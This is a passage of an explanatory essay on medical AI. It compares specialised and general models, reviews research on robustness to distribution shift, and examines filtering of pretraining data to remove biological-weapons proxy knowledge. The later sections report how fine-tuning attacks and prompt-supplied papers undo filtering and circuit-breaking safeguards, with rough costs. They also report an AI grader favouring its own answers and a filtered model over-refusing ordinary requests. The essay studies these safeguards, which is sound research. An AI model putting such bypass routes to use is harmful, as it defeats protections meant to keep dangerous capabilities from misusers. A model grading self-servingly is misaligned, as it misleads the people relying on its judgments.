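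Exam questions are tidier than most of what a medication assistant would read. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the study, increases the number of pairs to ten and adds eight tests that use real clinical notes. Some ask what an abbreviation stands for, and others ask whether the patient has a condition such as diabetes. On these eight tests, the medical models did better in 26.7 percent of comparisons, tied in 16.7 percent and did worse in 56.7 percent. When the researchers fine-tuned both models in each pair on the tasks themselves, the medical models were ahead by an average of 1.6 percent on medical knowledge but showed no significant overall gain on clinical notes.

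These comparisons come close to isolating the effect of the training text. But only four of the ten medical models learned purely from papers and guidelines. Another four also trained on exam questions or chat logs, and the developers of the remaining two haven't disclosed what they used. Several of the general models had already been through post-training, and further training on plain articles may have weakened their ability to follow instructions, which would lower the resulting medical models' scores for reasons unrelated to medicine. The general models had quite possibly trained on many of the public papers already, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of text a model has never seen.

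More recent medical models do better against the base models they were built from. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks in *Medmarks* and ranked them by win rate, roughly how often a model beats the others. MedGemma, Google's medical version of Gemma 3, had a higher win rate than its base at both 4 billion parameters (0.378 against 0.321) and 27 billion (0.502 against 0.461). Baichuan-M3, a Chinese medical model, was about level with its base on questions with checkable answers (0.598 against 0.603) and ahead on open-ended ones (0.568 against 0.516). A third medical model, AntAngelMed, is harder to judge because one set of figures in *Medmarks* shows a clear gain over its base and another shows almost none.

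Warner and colleagues describe these medical models as fine-tuned versions of general ones. The gains may come from better post-training rather than a different corpus, which would support the opponents' plan for the hospital. The gains still show that the poor results in Jeong's pairs were not inevitable.

### Hospital records and published papers

The poor results on clinical notes may arise because most medical models learn from the wrong kind of medical text. In *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of real clinical text, most medical models did worse than their general counterparts. *BRIDGE* attributes this partly to developers starting from outdated general models and partly to their training on research papers instead of patient records. Patient records are full of abbreviations, fragments and repeated phrases, unlike the fluent, edited prose of papers.

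Jiang and colleagues trained the Lang1 models, which have between 100 million and 7 billion parameters, on the mixture of NYU records and web text described above. They used 668,331 notes to build a test with five tasks that matter to hospital managers: predicting whether a patient will die within 30 days, whether the patient will be readmitted within 30 days, how long the stay will be, which other illnesses the patient has, and whether the insurer will refuse to pay.

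The score is AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome above one who doesn't. Guessing gives 50 percent. Without fine-tuning, both general and specialised models scored only 36.6 to 71.7 percent on every task except predicting death. After fine-tuning, the 1-billion-parameter Lang1 model beat fine-tuned general models up to 70 times its size by 3.6 to 6.8 percent. It also worked well on records from another health system.

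This is the best evidence that professional text helps, though the records seem to help only when combined with fine-tuning. Size can't explain the result, since the smaller model did better. Other differences might, such as the architecture or the quality of the web text. A strict test would compare Lang1 with an otherwise identical model trained on the same amount of web text and no records. Checking a medication order against a patient's history is probably more like these tasks than like an exam question, so I expect the medication assistant to benefit too, though perhaps less.

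Unlike papers, records contain private details about patients that a model may memorise. Lehman and colleagues note that the University of Florida trained models with billions of parameters on its own patients' notes and did not release them, probably for this reason. Each hospital system may therefore have to train its own model, and few have 80 billion tokens of text to train on.

### Comparisons between finished products

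Most headlines comparing medical and general AI come from tests of whole products, which differ in so many ways that the tests can't isolate the effect of the training corpus. The tests are still useful to a hospital choosing a product to buy.

Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMedBench*, collected 2,756 cases from online medical communities and graded the answers of 38 models against checklists drawn from verified physicians' replies. GPT-5.2, a general model, scored highest, at 39.2 percent. The best medical model, Baichuan-M3, scored 25.6 percent, and the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma scored 5.9 percent. Yan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to scale, which is plausible because they didn't match the models by size. GPT-4.1, made by the same company as GPT-5.2, graded the answers, and its scores correlated only moderately with those of physicians (0.54).

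In *From Small to Large* (2026), a November study of exam-style questions, the same 27-billion-parameter MedGemma beat two larger general models, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3. A medical model can evidently make up for some difference in size, especially on exams, but it has not yet caught up with the strongest general models.

Retrieval also complicates the comparison, because it can supply medical knowledge that the training corpus lacked. Yan and colleagues gave models access to medical literature on cases from January 2026. Qwen3-14B, a small general model, improved from 8.7 to 15.5 percent, while GPT-5.2 rose only from 36.8 to 37.2 percent. Among the leading models' worst answers, missing knowledge accounted for at most about 8 percent of the failures. Far more often, the model had the relevant knowledge but failed to apply it to the patient, for example by not accounting for another illness,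 and training on more medical text might not fix that.

The best specialised system is sometimes hardly a language model. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested three general models on finding the medical terms in discharge summaries and giving each its code from SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of clinical concepts. Without retrieval, between 11 and 19 percent of the codes they produced did not exist. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, reached an F1 score of 61, against 78 for KIRI, an open-source system that uses a dictionary. Retrieval removed nearly all the invented codes, but Claude's F1 score fell to 23.

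Born and colleagues mostly work for Emtelligent, which sells the system that came first in their test, and they acknowledge that their way of labelling the data favoured it. KIRI is the fairer comparison, but its developers didn't win by choosing a better pretraining corpus. KIRI can only pick codes that exist and, unlike the general models, had trained on labelled examples of the task. Amazon's specialised product scored just 22, so building a system for the task doesn't guarantee a good score either. These results are another reason for the medication assistant to leave look-ups to an ordinary program.

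The most public dispute is about OpenEvidence, a tool that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature. In June 2026, researchers at NYU Langone published a study in *Nature Medicine* in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all beat OpenEvidence and a rival, UpToDate Expert AI. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini scored 97.4 percent on licensing questions and OpenEvidence scored 89.6. On HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations, GPT scored 88.0 percent and OpenEvidence 62.6.

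Three AI models graded those two tests. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that peer reviewers objected because general models may have seen the answers in training. The researchers then added 100 real questions from physicians and had 12 physicians grade the responses, and the general models did better again. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said they had asked for access to its model for a competing product and that it had refused. Eric Oermann, who led the study, stands by the results and says the team made the required disclosures. Spichak does not name the study's funder.

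Later that month, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) reported the opposite result in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. In their study, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions in their own specialties, without knowing which system had written which. OpenEvidence won more often than it lost against GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Its wins exceeded its losses by 24.7 percentage points on accuracy and by 38.8 on source quality.

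None of these researchers is affiliated with OpenEvidence, and the statistician didn't know which system was which. But the company helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and about 1 percent completed the evaluation. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy was 22.6 points among physicians who didn't use the product, compared with 33.8 points among those who did.

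The source of the questions could be a simpler explanation than bias. According to Feng and colleagues, the NYU team took its physicians' questions from a hospital's ChatGPT system, while Feng's team took theirs from OpenEvidence. In each study, the winner was the kind of tool whose users had supplied the questions. Doctors may well ask the two kinds of tool different questions. The studies also graded answers differently. On HealthBench questions, Feng's physicians still preferred OpenEvidence, by 14.1 points on accuracy, whereas the NYU team's AI graders had put it far behind. When Feng and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as a grader, it strongly favoured its own answers.

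Neither study isolates the effect of training data, because any advantage OpenEvidence has could come from its search tools or the way it presents answers. Feng and colleagues credit "substantial engineering and customization". Oermann also helped develop Lang1, whose paper argues that general models are not clinical enough. The two findings are compatible, because a general model can be better at answering doctors' medical questions and still be worse, even after fine-tuning, at predicting from a patient's record what will happen next.

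### Accuracy in place of safety

Nearly all these studies measure how often a model's answers are correct or preferred, which can be misleading for critical uses. Suppose two medication assistants each check 1,000 orders, of which 10 are dangerous. The first catches all 10 but raises 20 false alarms, so its accuracy is 98 percent. The second raises no false alarms but misses five dangerous orders, so its accuracy is 99.5 percent. A benchmark would rank the second assistant higher, even though patients would be much safer with the first.

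Yan and colleagues are an exception because they report safety separately. GPT-5.2 failed 38 percent of the safety criteria and Baichuan-M3 failed 48 percent, so the general model did better on safety too, but a hospital would find neither rate reassuring. Warner and colleagues acknowledge that *Medmarks* includes little safety testing. The physicians in Feng's study judged which of two answers was more accurate, but their choices don't show how often either answer would have hurt someone. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher whom Spichak interviewed, sees too little evidence that any of these systems improves patient outcomes.

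Professional text could matter more for safety than for average scores if it helps mainly with rare drugs and odd abbreviations, which make up a small part of any benchmark. It could matter less if the dangerous mistakes come from failing to connect facts the model already has. A hospital could test this by taking two copies of a general model, continuing to pretrain only one on patient records, fine-tuning both on the same corrected orders, and counting how many dangerous orders each misses. If the copies missed 2 percent and 1 percent of dangerous orders, the hospital would need roughly 2,300 dangerous orders for each copy to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

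## Whether broad data makes a model more reliable in unfamiliar situations

Patient records may help a model with ordinary hospital work, but a critical system also has to handle cases its designers didn't foresee. These cases can be common as a group even when each one is rare. Suppose 500 dangerous drug combinations each appear in one of every 100,000 orders. A hospital with 1,000 orders a day would see any particular combination about four times a year, but it would see one of the 500 about five times a day. Supporters of general models argue that broad training data prepares a model for these cases better than a narrow professional corpus does.

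### Distribution shift and how to measure it

A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the cases it is used on. The inputs may change while the right answers stay the same, as when a note refers to a "water tablet" instead of furosemide. The right answers may also change, as when a regulator halves the maximum dose of a drug. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, notes that this second kind of shift may require further training on new examples. Broad pretraining data could help a model interpret "water tablet", but text written before the regulator's change does not contain the new maximum dose.

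Researchers measure robustness by comparing a model's scores on familiar and unfamiliar cases. If the medication assistant judges 95 percent of ordinary orders correctly and 85 percent of unusual ones, the gap is 10 points. The gap alone can mislead. An assistant that scores 60 percent on both has no gap, but patients would be much safer with the first assistant.

Models that do better on familiar cases also tend to do better on shifted ones, so a high score under shift may only reflect a good model. To separate the two, researchers plot many ordinary models and fit a curve β, which predicts accuracy on shifted cases from accuracy on familiar ones. The *effective robustness* of a new model f is how far it beats that prediction:

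effective robustness = accuracy on shifted cases − β(accuracy on familiar cases)

If ordinary models that score 95 percent on familiar orders usually score 80 percent on unusual ones, an assistant that scores 95 percent on familiar orders and 85 percent on unusual ones has an effective robustness of 5 points. This measure is mainly useful for finding which training choices make models robust. A hospital choosing a product should care more about the 85 percent score on unusual orders.

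### The argument for breadth and the early experiments

The argument for broad data is that it makes shortcuts less useful for prediction. A model trained only on hospital notes can predict many words from habits of layout and abbreviation that hold nowhere else. These shortcuts fail more often in varied text, so training favours features that work in many settings, such as what a drug does to the body. A model that relies on those features should lose less accuracy when the wording or setting changes.

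*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) was an early test of thirteen language models on seven datasets, each arranged so that the test cases differed from the training cases. For example, a model might learn from short reviews by film critics and then be tested on long reviews by the public. Some models were older designs, and others were transformers, the design behind today's language models, that had already learned from large amounts of general text. In judging how similar two sentences were, an older network performed more than 35 percent worse on the unfamiliar cases, while RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, performed slightly better on them. BERT, another pretrained transformer, learned a reasoning task from telephone transcripts and scored 81.4 percent on new telephone transcripts, 82.3 percent on letters and 80.8 percent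 on face-to-face conversations.

These results are good evidence that pretraining helps but weaker evidence that breadth does. The claim about diverse data rests mostly on RoBERTa being more robust than the larger version of BERT, which was trained on less text, and the two models differ in other ways too. The amount of data can't fully explain robustness either. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that BERT learned from about 3 billion tokens, while GloVe, a set of word representations used in some of the older models, came from about 840 billion. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, found that pretrained transformers were less robust than older models when exposed to noisy data.

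The best-known evidence that training data drives robustness comes from image models. OpenAI trained its CLIP model on 400 million captioned pictures. On a new version of ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test, most earlier models lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy, while CLIP lost only 6. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible reasons for CLIP's smaller drop: the number of pictures, the kind of pictures, the captions used in training, the wording used in testing, and the training method.

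Researchers recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet pictures, then trained some models on the pictures with captions and others on the same pictures with plain labels. The captions did not make the models more robust. The researchers then trained a model on nearly 15 million Flickr photographs, using very little of the accompanying text, and it was almost as robust as a CLIP model trained on the same photographs with all their captions. Earlier work had already ruled out the size of the training set by showing that training on a random part of it changes accuracy but not effective robustness, so the remaining explanation for the robustness was the choice of pictures.

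Fang and colleagues credit the greater diversity of the pictures. But their experiments swapped one source for another without varying diversity alone. The Flickr photographs may simply have looked more like the pictures in the shifted tests.

### When mixing sources dilutes robustness

Several of the same researchers then examined what happens when a developer adds more sources (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, *Quality Not Quantity*, 2022). They trained CLIP models on six collections of 5 to 15 million captioned images each. No collection was best under every shift. Stock photographs from Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, while pictures from Reddit gave the most robustness for household objects in unusual positions and places.

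When half the images came from Flickr and half from a general web crawl, the model's robustness fell between that of models trained on each source alone. Using all 30 million images from both sources, instead of 15 million, didn't change this. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that developers should test each source separately and use more of the good ones, because adding sources at random dilutes the benefit of the best ones.

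To follow this advice, a developer has to know which shift to prepare for. A developer who doesn't know might prefer the mixture, because it never did as badly as the worse of the two sources. That is an advantage for a critical system, even if the mixture is never the best choice for any one shift. The dilution may also be less severe in today's language models, which have far more room for different kinds of material than the small image models in these experiments.

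A recent language experiment fits that guess. In *BERnaT*, Azurmendi, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues (2025) pretrained models for classifying Basque text on 1.22 billion words of mostly standard Basque, on a smaller collection of social media posts and classical literature full of dialect, or on both. The smaller models did better when trained on only standard or only non-standard text, while the larger ones did better when trained on both. Adding the informal and historical text improved results on that kind of text without worsening them on standard tasks.

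However, the added text closely resembled the harder tests. Adding Basque tweets improved results on Basque tweets, and a careful coverage standard would also have led to that improvement. The experiment doesn't show that variety prepares a model for a shift nobody thought of.

### Narrow corpora in recent tests

Broad data could make a model more reliable by improving how it handles unfamiliar cases, or just by leaving fewer cases unfamiliar. Recent work gives more support to the second explanation.

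*Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025) studied the first possibility with tiny transformers and artificial data. The data contained 100 "facts", each a pair of tokens that belong together, and ten kinds of surrounding sequence. Each fact appeared in only some of the ten kinds during training and was tested in the others. In some set-ups, a model trained on each fact in very few kinds of sequence never learned to recall it in new ones, however long the training lasted. More variety slowed learning at first but gave better results in the end. With little training time, a moderate amount of variety worked best.

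This variety comes from presenting the same fact in many settings, so a developer can supply it without collecting text on many subjects. *It's All Training* (2026) describes *SYNTH*, a corpus built in roughly this way. Developers at the French company Pleias and several universities took 58,698 Wikipedia articles and used language models to turn each passage into about 100 different questions with answers. With other exercises added, the corpus came to almost 80 billion tokens. A model with 600 million weights trained on it beat otherwise identical models trained on English Wikipedia or on educational PDFs by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests, although the other two also received post-training. So a small, carefully built corpus can beat a larger one with the same amount of computing, at least for small models.

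The team also tested a larger model on subjects outside the chosen articles. The table compares it with OLMoE, a web-trained model that uses about as many weights for each token. Precision is the share of checkable claims that were correct.

| Model and subjects | Declined to answer | Precision when it answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SYNTH model, subjects in its corpus | 20% | 82% |
| SYNTH model, subjects outside its corpus | 67% | 62% |
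| OLMoE, the same outside subjects | 7% | 81% |

The SYNTH model often flagged questions it couldn't answer, which a hospital would value because a pharmacist can take over when the assistant declines. Its developers had taught it to do this by making a fifth of the training questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge. But when it answered questions on unfamiliar subjects, 38 percent of its checkable claims were wrong, twice OLMoE's rate. OLMoE had also trained on about 100 times as many tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of breadth. The subjects were probably familiar to OLMoE, since Wikipedia and much of the web cover them, so its advantage most likely came from having fewer gaps in its training data.

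Narrow synthetic corpora also depend on broad data more than their size suggests. Pleias generated SYNTH with versions of Gemma and Qwen, general models from Google and Alibaba, so the skill in rephrasing came from those companies' broad pretraining. *BeyondWeb* (2025) describes another synthetic corpus, made by rewriting real web documents in a range of styles. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) reports a small experiment in which a mixture of real and synthetic text gave better results on unfamiliar tasks than either did alone.

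Broad pretraining also does not remove the need for suitable data later on. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) fine-tuned copies of three general models on real chatbot requests from one period, group of users or place. They tested each copy on requests from another, against a rival copy fine-tuned on requests like those in the test. Over 192 such settings, the mismatched copy lost 73 percent of comparisons on average, and 88 percent when the shift was between groups of users. Another AI model chose the winners, and a losing answer may still be good enough, so these figures do not measure falls in accuracy. Still, all the copies had broad pretraining, and it did not make up for fine-tuning on mismatched requests. A hospital that fine-tunes its assistant on one ward's orders should expect something similar when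 another ward starts using it.

### A rare drug interaction in a patient's own words

Current models handle lay language fairly well when it is the only change to a question. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), replacing professional terms with everyday ones lowered the accuracy of open models by 1.8 percentage points on average and did not lower that of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small general model. False information in the question lowered accuracy by 6.8 and 8 points, respectively. *BioPulse-QA* (2026) reports that typing errors in questions about drug labels made no difference to any of four general models.

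Medical training doesn't reliably make a model more or less consistent when questions are reworded. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) reworded 200 medical questions in up to ten ways, including from clinical into lay language, and a clinician confirmed that the meaning was unchanged. They then counted how often 16 small open models changed their answers. Some medical models were among those that changed their answers least often, but as a group they were not consistently better or worse than general ones. Most medical models of this kind started as general models, so the comparison doesn't test how a model would do if it had never seen ordinary language.

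A model trained only on medical text could miss a rare danger when a patient's note describes it in everyday words. Suppose a man's admission note records that since he gave up smoking he "gets through a bag of those black Dutch sweets a day", and a doctor orders digoxin, a heart drug. The sweets are liquorice. Eating a lot of liquorice can lower the potassium in the blood, which makes digoxin more toxic. Medical papers and patient records probably cover both effects. The fact that black Dutch sweets are liquorice is more likely to come from recipes, travel writing and people chatting about sweets, so a developer who kept only medical text could easily remove it.

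A conventional interaction checker would not fill this gap. *MixRx* (2026) points out that look-up tables depend on exact names and fail on misspellings, synonyms and hospital slang. An ordinary program could still flag liquorice with digoxin if a language model first recognised the sweets as liquorice, but that recognition is the step that most needs broad knowledge.

Broad data isn't enough to make a model reliable. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) records an AI model answering that there were "no major interactions" between a common type of antidepressant and ibuprofen, which together raise the risk of bleeding in the gut. That risk is well documented, so the model very likely was trained on it but failed to use it. Adding text on other subjects would not fix this kind of failure.

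The opposite approach is to keep the model narrow and let it decline. *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026) describes MIND, a psychiatry model that generally couldn't answer questions about drug interactions. Its developers suggest training it on more drug labels, but they also defend leaving such questions to a clinician. Declining is reasonable when a patient has asked a question, because the patient knows they didn't get an answer. But the medication assistant checks orders that nobody has questioned. If it doesn't recognise that the sweets matter, it has no reason to decline and will let the order through.

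The hospital can test for this with fairly little work. Pharmacists could take a few hundred orders with known dangers, rewrite the relevant details as patients might put them, and count how many more dangers the assistant misses than it did with the original wording. If the difference is large, further training on patients' own descriptions might reduce it. But the pharmacists can only rewrite dangers they have thought of, so for the rest the hospital has to rely on the breadth of the model's existing training data.

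### Breadth and lack of curation

Breadth and lack of curation are different properties, though defenders of web corpora sometimes treat them as the same. Breadth is how many kinds of text a corpus contains, and curation is how carefully somebody chose, checked and recorded them. A raw web crawl is broad and uncurated, SYNTH is narrow and curated, and a copy of one anonymous drug forum would be narrow and uncurated. The Basque corpus is both fairly broad and curated. Azurmendi and colleagues named its sources and measured how much non-standard language each contains, from about 0.1 percent of sentences in Wikipedia to 73 percent in the classical literature.

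The effect of curation depends on what the curator removes. A filter that keeps only polished prose reduces breadth by discarding dialect, slang and hurried notes, which is why Azurmendi and colleagues object to many quality filters. Careful editing also doesn't guarantee robustness. In the image experiments, models trained on Wikipedia data were not reliably more robust than models trained on sources with hardly any filtering.

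The argument for broad data is therefore strongest against a rule that a critical model may learn only from professional text. It is much weaker against a coverage standard that requires professional text in addition to everything else, or against continued pretraining of a general model on patient records. It could even make a coverage standard more demanding, because a corpus for checking medication orders would need patients' language as well as doctors'.

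The case for broad data gives no reason to oppose provenance or documentation standards in themselves, since neither restricts what a corpus may contain. A strict provenance standard could still narrow a corpus indirectly if developers dropped whatever they couldn't trace, and informal writing is probably the hardest to trace. That would be a reason to design the standard carefully, for example by letting the record start at download, as EASA's guidance would allow.

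Supporters of broad data have their own reason to want documentation: without it, nobody can tell whether a model scores well on unusual cases because it is robust or because it has seen similar cases before. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with models that forecast numbers over time. One model did slightly better on a kind of data known to be in its pretraining corpus, but finding out why would require comparing several models with known corpora, and most developers don't disclose enough for that.

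## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the corpus

A developer who wants a broad corpus may still want to leave out a few subjects, such as how to make biological weapons. The third premise of the argument for scaling standards is that omitted material cannot do harm, and that omitting it does no greater harm. Researchers have tested this premise mainly for factual knowledge. Filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, probably because a model doesn't need specialized facts to be abusive.

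### How a filter works

Developers filter a web corpus with software, often in two steps. First, a program searches every document for a list of terms that are rare outside the unwanted subject. This search is crude, but it takes little enough computation to run on hundreds of millions of documents. A list that included "anthrax" would flag a laboratory protocol, a guide to vaccinating cattle and a review of the heavy metal band Anthrax. Second, a classifier, which is a small language model trained on labelled examples, estimates how likely each flagged document is to be about the unwanted subject. The developer picks a threshold and removes every document that scores above it.

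A filter can miss documents it should remove and remove documents it should keep. *Recall* is the share of unwanted documents it catches, and *precision* is the share of removed documents that are unwanted. Lowering the threshold for removal raises recall and usually lowers precision.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe one such filter in *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted to remove "proxy" knowledge, meaning biology that is fairly harmless in itself but stands in for the knowledge a weapon-maker would want. They had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on the subject, and kept a term only if those papers accounted for at least 40 percent of its appearances in their biology collection. The filter flagged any document that contained at least two of the resulting 6,178 terms.

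In tests, the list caught 98 percent of the documents on the subject, but only 44 to 58 percent of the documents it flagged were on the subject. More than a third of the test documents were on the subject. The share in a web corpus is far smaller, so a larger fraction of the documents flagged there must be harmless. The list flagged 8.42 percent of the web corpus. If 1 percent of the corpus is on the subject and the list still catches 98 percent of those documents, it would discard between seven and eight harmless documents for every dangerous one. The 1 percent figure is a guess, but it may not be far off. When the team removed only the flagged documents that the classifier rated at least 50 percent likely to be on the subject, they removed 0.94 percent of the corpus.

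More than 90 percent of documents never reached the classifier, so filtering took little computing power. Even the most thorough version of the filter added only 0.83 percent to the computing power needed for training.

### The *Deep Ignorance* models

The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The first stage used 500 billion tokens of web text, and the second used 50 billion tokens that included more science and worked instructions. One model trained on the unfiltered corpus. The "strong filter" used only the keyword list and removed every document it flagged, which came to 8.42 percent of documents in the first stage and 9.36 percent in the second. The "weak filter" was identical in the first stage, but in the second it kept flagged documents that the classifier cleared. The team used some text twice when training the filtered models,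 so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

A model can score well above chance on WMDP-Bio, the standard test of this proxy knowledge, without having that knowledge. Each question offers four answers, and always picking the longest gets 46 percent right. Three larger models scored between 50 and 55 percent without seeing the questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three had guessed correctly. They also made a "cloze" version, in which the model never sees the four answers together and the researchers compare the probability it assigns to each one.

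The table gives scores in percent. Guessing would score 25 on the first two tests. MMLU is a collection of exam questions on 57 subjects. The last column averages the MMLU score with scores on three tests of common sense and reading.

| Filter | Proxy knowledge, multiple choice | Proxy knowledge, cloze | MMLU | General average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
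| Strong | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

On the cloze test, the strong filter reduced the model's score to chance. On multiple choice, both filtered models scored about 10 points above chance, perhaps because some questions still contained clues to their answers, or because knowledge of related biology helped. General ability hardly changed. The weak filter's apparent gain in general ability is probably not real, since it came mostly from one reading test whose scores also fluctuated in the team's other experiments.

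O'Brien and colleagues also tried to improve on leaving the knowledge out by adding documents with deliberately false biology to the last stage of training. This didn't help, and it often raised the model's score on the proxy questions. They suspect that even false biology made the model familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

These results are encouraging, but they come from rather weak models. A model that gets 45 percent on MMLU has limited ability to work out a missing fact from related ones. Current models are far better at that, and nobody has published a comparable experiment at their scale.

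### Retraining a filtered model

In a safeguard called circuit breaking, developers train a finished model so that dangerous text scrambles its internal processing. This worked about as well as filtering before anyone tampered with the models. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the circuit breaking, while the filtered models showed no gain in dangerous knowledge. An honest company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own documents could therefore remove a safeguard without meaning to.

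The team deliberately attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the 24,453 papers the test was based on. The longest attacks took 10,000 steps and used about 300 million tokens. Developers' earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps, and often within a few dozen. The filtered models resisted the attacks more than ten times as well as the post-training safeguards did.

A defense ten times better than a very weak one is still not strong. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate that one such attack takes about 10 hours on a single high-end processor and costs roughly $50. They assume the attacker has the right papers and knows how to fine-tune a model. O'Brien and colleagues expect the papers to be the main obstacle. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000,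 and a collection of truly dangerous material would require more expertise. But they admit that nobody knows how good a collection an attacker would need.

Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. These models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, and biologists use them to predict, for example, what a mutation will do. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at viral proteins and barely affected their performance on other proteins, and the effect grew with model size. However, anyone can download viral protein sequences for free, and fine-tuning on them restored nearly all the lost ability, at a cost of less than $80 for the largest model.

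The resources needed for an attack rose steeply with model size, so they might become an obstacle for much larger models. For now, filtering seems to stop people who lack either the data or the skill, but it would not stop a well-funded laboratory. The people it stops could still be most of those who would misuse a model.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

The main limit of the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* is that models can still use facts supplied in the prompt, without any retraining. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well, even though they had never learned the facts in training.

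Circuit breaking did block this use of supplied text, and models with both circuit breaking and filtering resisted the attacks best overall. No combination of defenses stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that this weakness may matter less than it seems, because a user who can find the right document could read it themselves. That is a fair point about a single abstract, but it is less convincing for current AI agents, which can search for dozens of papers and combine them into a plan that the user couldn't have made without help. O'Brien, who co-led the study, has since written that filtering alone is insufficient for models with downloadable weights, and worries that companies treat it as a robust solution.

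Leaving dangerous material out of the corpus makes the harm harder to cause, but someone can put the material back by retraining the model or including it in the prompt. The first half of the premise is therefore too strong.

### Removing words in place of documents

A filter that removes whole documents throws away a lot of harmless text to get rid of a few sentences. It can also miss a dangerous sentence in a mostly harmless document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried removing only the relevant words. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as the unwanted subject and tried to keep knowledge of related biology.

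They first needed to label individual words, and the right label depends on context, since "virus" may be a medical term or a computer security term. They used a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, and found 600 that respond to medical text. If at least two of those 600 responded strongly to a word, they labelled it as medical. They then extended the labels to adjoining words, so that all of "insert the catheter" counted as medical and not only "catheter". Finally, they trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the corpus.

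There are two ways to use the result. *Loss masking* leaves the medical words in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. *Removal* also replaces those words with a blank placeholder, so they never reach the model. If a cheesemaking guide has one line on treating food poisoning, a document filter has to keep or discard the whole guide, while removal blanks out that line and keeps the rest.

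Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters on corpora from which they had filtered out between 3 and 50 percent of tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, the models lost less ability in biology when the filter removed individual tokens rather than whole documents.

The advantage grew with scale. A standard measure is how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered one. For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, this was about one thirtieth of the filtered model's computation after document filtering and one seven-thousandth after token removal. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), which is mainly about putting risky knowledge in removable modules, also found that data filtering scales well.

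The trend may not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that get past the filter, or from a few found by a search tool. The largest models in any of these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters.

#### Noisy labels

Filtering depends on accurate labels, and the classifier's output differed from its own training labels about 11 percent of the time. Rathi and Radford flipped some of its decisions at random to test how much such errors matter. A small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, though further errors reduced its effectiveness by less.

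A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by lowering the threshold and removing much more text. This removes nearly all the unwanted material along with a good part of the wanted material, but a large enough model can still learn the wanted subjects from what is left. The model does become somewhat worse at everything. Classifiers trained only on labels for whole documents or sentences could also pick out individual words nearly as well as classifiers trained on more precise labels.

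#### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

One objection to filtering is that a model must know a subject to recognise and decline questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest chat models to refuse health questions but still answer ordinary requests. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, which would make it useless as an assistant.

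Their explanation is that the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This makes refusal easy but imprecise. The filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily teach them to discuss the first and refuse the second. Recognising abuse is a different problem, because an abusive message may consist entirely of familiar words.

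#### Adding active suppression

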